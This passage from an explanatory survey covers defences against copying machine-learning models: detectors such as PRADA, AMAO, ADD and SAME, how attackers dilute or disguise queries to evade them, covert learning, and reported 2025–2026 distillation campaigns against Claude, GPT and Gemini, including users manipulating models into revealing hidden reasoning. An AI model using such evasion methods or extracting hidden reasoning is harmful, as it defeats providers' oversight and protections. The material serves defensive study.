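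Zhan and colleagues arrived at this by studying why ordinary distillation sometimes fails, using open models from the Gemma-3 and Qwen3 families. Much of the difference between teacher and student lay in tiny probabilities for common words that did not fit the context, so a student trained to match the full list spends much of its training fitting noise. On one set of hard knowledge questions, the Qwen3 teachers also favoured a student's wrong reasoning over its correct reasoning for 60 to 66% of the prompts, and the largest teacher did so most often. Hardening deliberately worsens such faults. In tests on mathematics, knowledge questions and instruction-following, the hardened teachers kept their own performance while the students' collapsed.

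A provider would face two difficulties in using this against copying through an API. Zhan and colleagues specify a stand-in with reasoning abilities and style similar to the student's, but the provider doesn't know which open model the copier will start from. Also, noise in the unlikely tokens can mislead only a student that trains on the full list of probabilities, but the copier may see only the text.

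The wording could still provide some protection, since the tuned teacher prefers text that the student would not have written. But a copier can still train on that text, and the text has to remain correct and readable for paying customers. The Nasty Teacher has the same weakness when a copier trains only on its labels, but the weakness matters more here because text is what a language model's customers are buying.

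## Detecting copying from the queries themselves

Hardening a model affects every client, but query-time detection lets the provider reserve its harsher measures for the clients it suspects. A detector is usually a formula that scores how suspicious behaviour is, plus a threshold above which the provider treats the behaviour as an attack.

Some detectors score each query on its own, while others score a client's whole stream of queries. Scoring single queries requires no records and works equally well when an attacker divides the work among many accounts, but it can flag honest people who send strange photographs. Scoring a stream averages out the odd photograph, but it requires storing something about every client and knowing which queries belong together.

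The provider will miss some attacks and accuse some honest clients. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of honest queries, or of honest clients, that it wrongly flags. These two rates can differ greatly for the same detector.

### Distances between one client's queries

PRADA, the detector that gave Juuti and colleagues' paper its name, scores streams. For each new query $x_i$, it finds the nearest earlier query from the same client that got the same label, and records the distance:

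$$d_i = \min_{j<i,\; y_j = y_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2$$

This is ordinary straight-line distance, with each pixel as one dimension. When a client sends unrelated natural images, the distances tend to follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances deviate too far from this curve.

Attackers who repeatedly alter a few real images break this pattern. Suppose an attacker changes each of the 784 pixels in a picture of a digit by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each picture made this way lies $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the one it was made from. If the labels don't change, a large share of the recorded distances will be 2.8 or less, so the distances will no longer form a bell curve.

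Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected every earlier extraction attack with no false positives. Those attacks all relied on artificial queries, because researchers assumed that the attacker had few natural images. KnockoffNet instead sends unrelated natural photographs, so the distances between them form a bell curve, as an honest client's do. PRADA compares a client's images only with each other, not with the images the service is meant for, so a stream of clothing images sent to a digit classifier can look normal. Jiang and colleagues found this when they plotted the distances. They also restored the bell curve for artificial queries by sending related images from different accounts.

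In *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set PRADA's threshold so that 95% of honest queries to a digit classifier passed, then sent pictures of clothing. PRADA missed 95.6% of them, about as many as it would have missed by flagging 5% of all queries at random.

### How confident the target model is

More directly, the provider can flag any query for which the target model's top class probability falls below a threshold $\lambda$. A digit classifier, for example, usually gives a high top probability to a real digit and a lower one to a picture of a shoe.

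This works less well for images that an attacker has altered to cross the decision boundary, because classifiers are often very confident about those. Jiang and colleagues' answer, in their AMAO system, is to divide the logits by a "temperature" $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}}, \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } \max_i p_i(T) \le \lambda$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities for all queries, including honest ones, so it is not obvious why this should help. With two classes it can't, because the query with the higher top probability stays ahead at every temperature, and the provider could get the same result by changing $\lambda$. With more classes, the temperature can change which query has the higher top probability.

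Suppose a ten-class classifier receives an honest photo and an attacking image. The photo's top logit is 6 above the runner-up and 20 above the other eight. The attacking image's top logit is 9 above all the others. At $T=1$ the top probabilities are 0.9975 for the photo and 0.9989 for the attack, so the attack looks slightly safer. At $T=10$ they are 0.38 and 0.21. The order reverses because a high temperature gives more weight to the clearly wrong classes, and an honest photo may be easy to confuse with one other class but look nothing like the rest.

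Jiang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda$ by assuming that the provider already has 100 attacking queries from each of the three attacks they studied. Settings tuned on one attack also worked well on the other two, though all three were known in advance. AMAO then gives each client a suspicion score $S$, the share of that client's queries that the detector has flagged. The score needs at least about 50 queries to be reliable.

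Chakraborty and colleagues combine four measures of uncertainty in RADEP:

$$U(x) = \alpha_1\big(1-P_{\max}(x)\big) + \alpha_2 H(x) + \alpha_3\big(1-M(x)\big) + \alpha_4\,\sigma(x)$$

$P_{\max}$ is the top probability. $H$ is the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. $M$ is the gap between the two highest probabilities. $\sigma$ measures how much the answer varies when the provider runs the model several times with random parts switched off. The provider sets the weights $\alpha$ using validation data and flags queries whose score exceeds a threshold.

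For a photo with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the first three measures are 0.335, 0.83 and 0.58. For one with 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006, they are 0.053, 0.23 and 0.10. They rise and fall together because they all summarise the same list of probabilities, so most of the new information probably comes from $\sigma$. Computing $\sigma$ also requires extra runs of the model, which the reported detection time of under 0.01 milliseconds presumably leaves out. RADEP also checks each client's behaviour for unusual query rates or unusually little variety within fixed time intervals.

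Chakraborty and colleagues tested RADEP on four datasets and three attacks. In each test, it classified between 72.5% and 95.9% of queries correctly, 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more than AMAO. The highest and lowest accuracy both came from the KnockoffNet attack, which was easiest to detect when it sent clothing images to the digit classifier and hardest when it sent digit images to the clothing classifier.

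The RADEP paper doesn't give false-positive rates, but they can be estimated from its other figures. Against JBDA-TR on CIFAR-10, RADEP had an accuracy of 81.9% and an F1 score of 0.82. The F1 score combines the share of attacking queries caught with the share of flags that are correct. If the test used equal numbers of honest and attacking queries, RADEP caught about 82% of the attacking queries and flagged about 19% of the honest ones. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of nearly 30% for digits sent to the clothing classifier.

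### Comparing a window of queries with the training data

Like PRADA, Mei and colleagues' detector, ADD, scores streams of queries, but it compares them with the provider's own data. It works on features, the list of numbers that a classifier computes from an image just before its last layer picks a class. For each class $c$, the provider stores the average $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the training images' features. The covariance describes how widely the features vary and which ones vary together.

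The provider also keeps the features of each account's latest $N$ queries, sorts them by predicted class, and computes their averages $\mu'_c$ and covariances $\Sigma'_c$. The squared Fréchet distance compares the two distributions:

$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c - \mu'_c \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_c + \Sigma'_c - 2(\Sigma_c \Sigma'_c)^{1/2}\Big)$$

With a single feature, this distance is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the training cats have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a client's supposed cats have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the distance is 4 even though the averages match. The account's score is the sum of these distances, each weighted by the share of the window that falls in that class.

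The table shows how often each detector missed an attacking query when the threshold let 95% of honest queries through. "Confidence" is the top probability without temperature scaling. USPS is another collection of handwritten digits, and STL-10 is another collection of photographs.

| Target model | Honest queries | Attacking queries | Confidence: missed (%) | PRADA: missed (%) | ADD: missed (%) |
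|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Same source | Clothing | 5.3 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Clothing | Same source | Digits | 90.6 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same source | CIFAR-100 | 34.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Same source | CIFAR-10 | 60.1 | 70.2 | 11.1 |
| Flowers | Same source | Indoor scenes | 51.2 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| Digits | USPS | Clothing | 56.8 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.8 | 49.2 | 1.1 |

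The last two rows are the most useful because real customers' photographs don't come from the provider's test set. A change of source hurts ADD much less than it hurts the confidence detector. Sorting by class also helps. When honest clients sent only three of the ten digit classes, ADD missed just 14.5% of attacking queries, while a version that ignored classes did badly.

ADD needed windows of 8 to 32 queries in most of these tests and 256 for CIFAR-100. With 8 queries and ten classes, most classes have one query or none, so the covariance can't contribute much and the score mainly reflects how far the images lie from the class averages. Storing 64 queries per account, with 256 features each, takes 64 kilobytes, so a gigabyte is enough for about 16,000 accounts.

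These methods all assume that honest queries resemble the training data more than attacking ones do. Mei and colleagues state this openly and argue that someone with enough images like the provider's has no reason to steal the model. Their argument is doubtful, because images are often cheap and labels expensive. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker had every one of the target's training images and still gained a lot from 250 answers.

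### Rebuilding the image

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, returned to scoring single queries, mainly so that an attacker could not evade detection by using several accounts. Their detector uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild images with parts hidden. The provider trains it only on its own images. If those are images of digits, for example, the network learns to rebuild digits well but still rebuilds shoes poorly.

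An altered digit is still mostly a digit, so the autoencoder rebuilds it well and the error stays small. For this case Xie and colleagues add an auxiliary classifier, which learns to give the same answers as the target model when it sees the rebuilt images. On an honest query the two models mostly agree. On an altered one, the target model sees the alteration and the auxiliary model sees a rebuilt picture, and their answers tend to differ. The score adds the two signals:

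$$S(x) = \alpha \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\lVert F(x) - F_{\text{aux}}(\hat{x}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image, $F$ the target model and $F_{\text{aux}}$ the auxiliary one.

With the threshold set to catch 95% of KnockoffNet's queries, SAME flagged 1.3% of honest digits and 44% of honest CIFAR-10 photographs. For JBDA, the forerunner of JBDA-TR, its false-positive rates were 27% on the digits and 57% on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues also tested disagreement between EDM's ensemble members as a warning sign, which flagged 73% of honest photographs in the KnockoffNet test. SAME is therefore the best of the detectors they compared on CIFAR-10, but it flags too many honest queries for a provider to block a client over a single flagged query.

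### Hiding attacking queries among ordinary ones

A stream detector relies on many weak signals adding up, and an attacker can dilute them by also sending harmless cover queries. *Fraternal Twins* (2017), which protected decision trees by checking how a client's past queries fell around the tree's boundaries, included a test in which the attacker sent 40 cover queries for every real one.

Jiang and colleagues estimate how many more queries an attacker needs to evade AMAO by mixing attack queries with ordinary ones. Suppose the detector catches 80% of attack queries, and the provider flags a client when 10% of that client's queries look malicious. If a share $m$ of the client's queries are attacks, the detector will flag a share $0.8m$ of all the client's queries, so the attacker must keep $m$ below $0.1/0.8 = 12.5\%$. Fewer than one query in eight can then be an attack, so the attacker needs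 at least eight times as many queries. Jiang and colleagues estimate about ten times as many.

The calculation leaves out false positives. If the detector flags a share $f$ of honest queries and a share $t$ of attacking ones, the client's expected suspicion score is

$$S = t\,m + f\,(1-m)$$

and the attacker stays under a threshold $\theta$ as long as

$$m < \frac{\theta - f}{t - f}$$

Jiang and colleagues describe the 80% as the detector's accuracy. If the detector is equally accurate on honest queries, it flags 20% of them. An honest client's expected score is then 0.2, twice the threshold. About 95% of honest clients would be over the threshold after 50 queries, and nearly all after a few hundred.

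The provider can raise the threshold, of course. The table assumes that the detector catches 80% of attacking queries.

| Honest queries flagged | Client threshold | Largest share of attacking queries that escapes | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 12.5% | 8 times |
| 5% | 0.10 | 6.7% | 15 times |
| 20% | 0.10 | None | Honest clients flagged too |
| 20% | 0.25 | 8.3% | 12 times |
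| 20% | 0.40 | 33.3% | 3 times |

A threshold of 0.25 seems to solve the problem only if honest clients are all alike. A hospital with an old scanner, or a shop that photographs everything in bad light, might have 35% of its queries flagged every month. The provider has to set the threshold above the flagged rate of its most unusual honest customers, and at 0.40 the attacker pays only three times as much. Hooda and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, study the same trade-off in a related problem, catching people who use many similar queries to search for adversarial examples. They derive upper limits on the detection rate and show how these depend on the false positives that the provider accepts.

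Even an eightfold increase in cost may not deter an attacker. KnockoffNet's 60,000 queries would become 480,000, which would cost $480 to $960 at the $1 to $2 per thousand that Orekondy and colleagues quoted. Jiang and colleagues rely more on the argument that the attacker won't have hundreds of thousands of harmless images. But $S$ counts queries without checking whether they are new, so an attacker could keep sending the same harmless image unless the provider checked separately for repeats. Jiang and colleagues concede that AMAO is less effective against someone who has the provider's training images without the labels, and suggest comparing incoming queries with those images.

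Mei and colleagues examined mixing in more detail. Suppose an attacker has 5,000 realistic images and knows that a window passes if at least 10% of it is realistic. By sending nine strange images after every realistic one, the attacker can get 50,000 queries past any window of ten or more. A window of five limits this to 25,000, because every five queries must then include a realistic image. Smaller windows are therefore harder to get past, but larger ones give more reliable statistics.

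In Mei and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10, realistic images made up 10% of the attacker's queries. Flagged clients received random labels, and the copy reached only 25.9% accuracy, compared with 89.3% without the defence. They count this as a success because the attacker would have done better by sending only the 5,000 realistic images. But a copy made that way was 70.8% accurate, and ADD has no basis for flagging any of the queries used to train it.

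### When attackers are rare

Most detection experiments use similar numbers of honest and attacking queries, but most of a real provider's clients are presumably honest, so a larger share of the same detector's flags would be false alarms in practice.

Imagine a provider with 100,000 clients, of whom 1 in 1,000 is an attacker. Its detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest clients. The detector flags 90 of the 100 attackers and about 100 of the 99,900 honest clients. Slightly more than half of the flagged clients have done nothing wrong. In general, if $b$ is the share of clients who attack, the chance that a flagged client is an attacker is

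$$\frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

with $t$ and $f$ now measured per client. At a false-positive rate of 1%, only about 8% of flagged clients would be attackers. For 90% of them to be attackers, the rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

It would also be hard to confirm that a detector is this good. A provider that tests 3,000 honest clients without a false alarm can be reasonably sure that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, but only for clients like those 3,000. Experiments in which one or two public image collections stand in for honest clients can't provide that assurance.

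Xie and colleagues, unusually, varied the share of attacking queries. As it fell from 90% to 1% on CIFAR-10, the AUROC, a common measure of detection quality, fell only from 89.4% to 86.9%. The AUROC is the chance that a random attacking query scores higher than a random honest one. But their measure of precision, which reflects how many of the flagged queries are attacks, fell from 96.0% to 50.9%. At the 1% level, a threshold that catches 90% of attacking queries also flags 46.6% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 queries, the provider would flag 90 attacks and roughly 4,600 honest queries, so about 1 flag in 50 would be correct.

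A weak signal can still be useful if the response to it is mild. Asking a flagged client to verify an address does less damage than closing the account, so a provider might reasonably ask even when the evidence is too weak to justify closing it.

### What query monitoring cannot catch

All these detectors depend on the attacker having to send unusual queries, but how much an attacker gains from such queries varies greatly from model to model.

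Finding a simple yes/no threshold to within a thousandth takes about ten chosen queries or a thousand random ones. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) prove that the same gap, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen queries against $1/\varepsilon$ random ones for a precision of $\varepsilon$, holds for a straight line that separates two classes and passes through a known point. A perfect detector of chosen queries would force the copier to send a hundred times as many queries to make such a copy, but the copier could still make it while behaving exactly like a customer. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats copying in general as a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples. It shows that one proposed defence fails against older methods that learn from examples they did not choose, and suggests that preventing extraction may require the provider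 to sacrifice accuracy.

For some models the gap is much larger. Computer scientists believe that learning them from random examples would take an infeasible amount of computing, although learning them from chosen queries is easy. For such a model, a detector that forced every client to send random-looking queries could in theory guarantee that nobody could make a copy.

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, showed how to get around this. Their learner sends queries that look random to anyone watching, but it holds a secret that makes them useful to it. The basic trick is easiest to see with a parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are on.

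Suppose a model takes four bits and computes the parity of the first and third. A copier wants to know whether the first bit matters. The query 1000 would settle it, but it looks suspicious. The copier has already sent two random strings, 0110 and 1101, and got the answer 1 for both. Adding these strings bit by bit, with $1+1=0$, gives 1011. The copier adds this "mask" to 1000 and sends the result, 0011. The model answers 1. The three strings sent add up to 1000, and a parity function's answer to a sum of strings is the sum of its answers to each string, so the answer to 1000 must be $1+1+1=1$. The copier has learned that the first bit matters without sending the suspicious query.

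With four bits, a monitor could try every combination of earlier queries. In the real construction, the copier combines a secret selection of long strings and flips a few bits at random. Without the flips, the monitor could find the selection by solving linear equations. The flips also introduce errors into the decoded answers, but the copier can cope with these if there are few enough flips.

The hiding relies on the Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) assumption. Suppose someone computes the parity of the same secret set of positions in many random bit strings, then randomly flips some of the answers. LPN says that no efficient program can tell those answers from coin tosses. Under a strong form of this assumption, Canetti and Karchmer extended the method from parities to decision trees whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs. Their definition of covertness requires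 that someone with only random examples be able to produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient program can distinguish from the real one, so watching the copier reveals nothing more than random examples would.

In 2023 this led to a theorem about observational defences, a broad class that tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers from copying the model. If the strong form of LPN holds, no efficient observational defence for models computable by polynomial-size decision trees can satisfy a basic form of completeness and also be sound. The attacker does not need to know how the detector is built or tailor the attack to it.

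So no proof can show that query monitoring is safe for every model. A provider that wants a guarantee would have to base it on special properties of its model or its customers. In the cases the theorem covers, examining the queries with a better statistical test or a larger network does not help.

The theorem is much less informative about an actual image service. Covert queries look like random strings of bits, so they blend in only where honest queries do too, and photographs don't look random. A masked query to a bird classifier would resemble static, which a detector such as ADD or SAME should flag. The 2023 work extends covert learning to inputs whose bits are independent but not evenly balanced, and only for models that depend on very few of those bits. That extension doesn't cover photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Nobody has shown whether a copier can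 disguise informative queries to a large neural network as ordinary photographs.

"Efficient" in these proofs also means only that the work grows no faster than some power of the input's length, which could still require far more queries than a real budget allows. The theorem covers only what a provider can infer from queries, so it doesn't apply to payment records or limits on volume. A provider could also alter its answers, but Canetti and Karchmer partly counter this defence with a "verifiable" version, in which a learner who has some correctly labelled random examples can detect tampering and stop.

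Later work has mostly taken covert learning in other directions. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) spreads the queries over several servers and hides the result from any group of servers that doesn't include all of them. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to quantum data.

Someone copying a language model needs hardly any of this, because the useful queries are often ones that paying customers send anyway. The content of a single question is therefore almost useless for detection. A detector has to rely on an account's pattern of use, such as its volume, timing and range of subjects, which the copier can obscure by spreading the queries over many accounts.

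## Detecting copying spread over many accounts

*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on July 24 and 25, 2026, OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one extraction pattern, an average of four prompts per user. Jiang and colleagues' AMAO needs about 50 queries from a client before its suspicion score becomes reliable, so a detector that examined one account at a time would have had far too little data. Providers of language models now try to judge groups of accounts that seem to be under common control.

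A made-up case shows how much grouping can help. Suppose a detector flags 80% of copying prompts and 20% of honest ones, and the provider acts against an account when at least three of its four prompts are flagged. This rule catches 82% of the copying accounts and 2.7% of the honest ones. With 4,000 copying accounts and a million honest ones, about 27,000 of the 30,500 accounts the provider acts against are honest.

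Now suppose the provider knows that 100 accounts belong together, and counts flags over all 400 of their prompts. If the detector flags a share $f$ of honest prompts, its flag rate over $n$ honest prompts varies around $f$ with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

which is 20 percentage points for 4 prompts and 2 for 400. The detector will flag close to 20% of an honest group's prompts and close to 80% of a copying group's, and chance will practically never confuse the two.

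The formula assumes that honest prompts are independent of one another, which isn't true of prompts from one office or one school class. The provider also has to group the accounts correctly first, which is the harder part.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described three campaigns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed the campaigns to three Chinese AI companies.

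| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted | Basis for Anthropic's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Request metadata, traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
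| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched public product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Over a month that would be 22 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. But the campaigns differed widely. Anthropic puts Moonshot's accounts in the hundreds, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, which leaves an average of fewer than 600 for accounts in the other two campaigns. A cap on each account's use might therefore have caught Moonshot's campaign but missed most of MiniMax's.

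Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to shift so much traffic so quickly, so the change is evidence that the accounts were centrally controlled.

Also in February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini. Google concluded from the breadth of the questions that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. Google attributed the extraction attempts it had seen to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any of them.

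OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes users who manipulated its models into writing out reasoning that OpenAI hides from clients. According to Johnson, the activity started at a low level on July 1, and the number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI fully disrupted it. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

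The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, all American agencies, made the widest accusation. Their joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns …*, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. It accused the six of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

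### Signals that tie accounts together

A provider can link accounts using information other than the prompts themselves. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, produced identical traffic patterns and coordinated their timing. It interpreted this as load balancing, in which a central program spreads requests over many accounts to get more through and avoid detection. Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory describes accounts that have similar registration and payment details and often switch between models.

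Prompts can help detect copying once there are enough of them. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by complete and transparent reasoning. Any customer might send that, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability.

The NSA, CISA and FBI add two signals based on subscription use. The first is a group of subscriptions that all stay near their limits. A flat monthly fee makes sense for the provider because most subscribers use far less than their limit. A team that shares a batch of subscriptions and keeps every one near its limit pays much less than it would if it were charged per token. The provider can detect this by comparing usage with the subscription. The second signal is an account that reaches maximum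 use immediately. A new customer usually tries a few things first, while an account that has just joined a pool can start receiving traffic at full speed.

These signals overlap, so a provider should be careful about adding them up. Colleagues in one office share a company card, a network and working hours because they work together, so three matches between their accounts are hardly better evidence than one.

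### Resold access

Much of this traffic reaches the provider through resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, and resellers there provide it through what the NSA, CISA and FBI call "transfer stations", which use their own accounts to forward customers' requests. SecureWorld says this access costs a fraction of the official price.

Resale of API access mixes many people's requests in one account and spreads one person's requests over many accounts. A per-client score therefore combines the activity of unrelated people. The provider can still learn who opened the account and who pays for it, but the person who wants the answers may be someone else.

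Resale also lowers the cost of hiding. In Jiang and colleagues' calculation, a copier had to pay for the harmless queries that disguised its copying, but a reseller's other customers supply and pay for such queries themselves. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. If a copier spread a million requests evenly across such a network, each account would carry only about 50.

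Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop copying spread over many accounts. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. OpenAI now bans whole networks of accounts together, work it described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 puts the scale at thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The stated aim is for copiers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost.

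If a new account costs a copier $10 (an invented price) and lasts for 670 exchanges, accounts add 1.5 cents to each exchange, or $240,000 for 16 million exchanges. If the provider closes accounts after 67 exchanges instead, the total rises to $2.4 million. That would stop a student or a small start-up, but a company training a model to compete with Claude might consider it cheap.

### What outsiders could check

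Outsiders can confirm very little about who ran these accounts. Anthropic lists the kinds of evidence it used and claims high confidence, but it published no network addresses or logs, and its sample prompt is an approximation. Johnson notes in CyberScoop that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for blaming Moonshot. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was sharing nothing more for security reasons, which is plausible because a copier who knew which details had linked the accounts would change them.

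Anthropic's attribution is the better supported of the two. It draws on several kinds of evidence, and in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Their agreement is useful, but those companies probably compete with the accused too, so they aren't impartial.

Some details in the advisory are odd. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which may explain part of the mismatch but not the dates given for the copying. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence, so training on its answers is hardly theft. These problems don't disprove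 the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies compiled the lists loosely.

A lab may also use its accounts for work other than collecting training examples. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software work, which may break Anthropic's rules on access but isn't copying. However, Anthropic says the prompts in all three campaigns differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, so ordinary programming probably doesn't account for most of them.

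The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't show how good the resulting models would have been without the copied answers. Those answers may have added little, as in Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet copy, where the same network did almost as well when trained on free labels. DeepSeek, which gets the most attention, accounted for under 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted.

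The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. After the White House made a similar one in April 2026, China's foreign ministry called it "slander", according to an Ars Technica report summarised in 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*. A day after the September advisory, the Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The second point is true, but the complaint is about fraudulent accounts and the lack of permission. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's claims, but its story included no reply.

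Critics have also noted that the disclosures serve the interests of those making them. Anthropic used its account to argue for export controls on advanced chips, saying that copying at scale requires them and explains some of the Chinese labs' fast progress. OpenAI's November report came with a call for legislation and stricter export controls, according to 新智元. SecureWorld describes the advisory as part of a broader push by the administration, and notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government probably knew. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* was openly sarcastic about the two companies complaining of data theft when they have trained models on a great deal of other people's writing.

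The counts may be accurate even though there was a motive for publishing them. It is easy to believe that people working for Chinese labs collected millions of Claude's answers through false accounts, since several companies describe the same methods and the practice is cheap. There is much less evidence that those labs could not have built their models otherwise. Google also reports copiers all over the world, so a list of six Chinese companies is incomplete.

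### Three recommendations, and who shares what

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three measures to American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, including usage that doesn't fit the subscription, maximum use by new accounts, and throughput on the scale of a large business.
2. Subtly change the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
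3. Share intelligence across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to several models, so that someone can see a campaign spread over all of them.

The changes in the second measure include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. According to SecureWorld, the agencies advise providers not to tell the account holder about the change, because a copier who knew would find a way around it. They do want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, which is possible only if a provider already knows which accounts are theirs. The agencies say the six companies test the quality of the answers they receive for signs of such countermeasures. Secrecy may therefore not last long against the best-organised copiers.

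The third measure addresses a gap in detection. If a copier sends a million requests to each of four providers, each provider sees only a quarter of them, and an intermediary may remove the details that would connect the requests.

Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. Johnson reports that OpenAI has shared information about the July campaign with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI companies. OpenAI also warned that other companies' models have the same vulnerability. Competitors can use this kind of information immediately without learning anything about a customer.

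The government's role is less clear. In April 2026 the White House promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, including on the copiers' tactics, and to help them develop defences, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare's commentators were "underwhelmed" by the specific commitments. In September, SecureWorld reported that there was still no established mechanism for sharing at the level the agencies want, and that it was unclear who would convene it or what legal protection the companies would have. For now, sharing seems to consist mainly of companies voluntarily warning one another.

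### The honest heavy user

An ordinary customer can show several of the signals in the advisory without training a model. For example, a small company might move its service for summarising insurance claims from another provider and reach its usage limit within an hour of opening an account. Its requests might all use the same template and be sent in batches by a program.

| Signal | An honest customer who produces it |
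|---|---|
| Shared payment details | A firm that buys accounts for its staff |
| Shared network addresses | A university |
| Synchronised timing | A class doing an exercise, or a nightly batch job |
| Repeated prompt patterns | An app that puts every customer's question into one template |
| Usage out of proportion to the subscription | A programmer who leaves agents working overnight |
| Full use from the first hour | A business moving from another provider |

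eSecurity Planet draws the reasonable conclusion that volume alone proves nothing, and that a provider has to combine evidence about identities, infrastructure and behaviour. Even then, most of the groups that look suspicious may be honest, for the same reason that most flagged clients can be honest when attackers are rare.

Wrongly banning a group also harms more customers than wrongly banning a single client. 新智元 compares OpenAI's network bans to *lianzuo*, the old Chinese practice of punishing an offender's associates too. If a provider closes 20,000 accounts a week and is wrong about 1% of them, it shuts out 200 honest customers a week. Some of them may have bought from a reseller without knowing that its accounts were fraudulent.

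A banned customer knows what has happened and can appeal, but a customer whose answers have been secretly made worse may blame the model or not notice. The insurance company's claims staff could be given bad summaries, and a benchmark tester could publish scores for a model that ordinary customers don't receive. SecureWorld adds that honest heavy users who have read the advisory can now reasonably wonder whether this is happening to them. It would be safer to make secret changes only when there is strong evidence that the same party controls the accounts, and to ask the customer a question first when the evidence is weaker.

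### What identity checks cost

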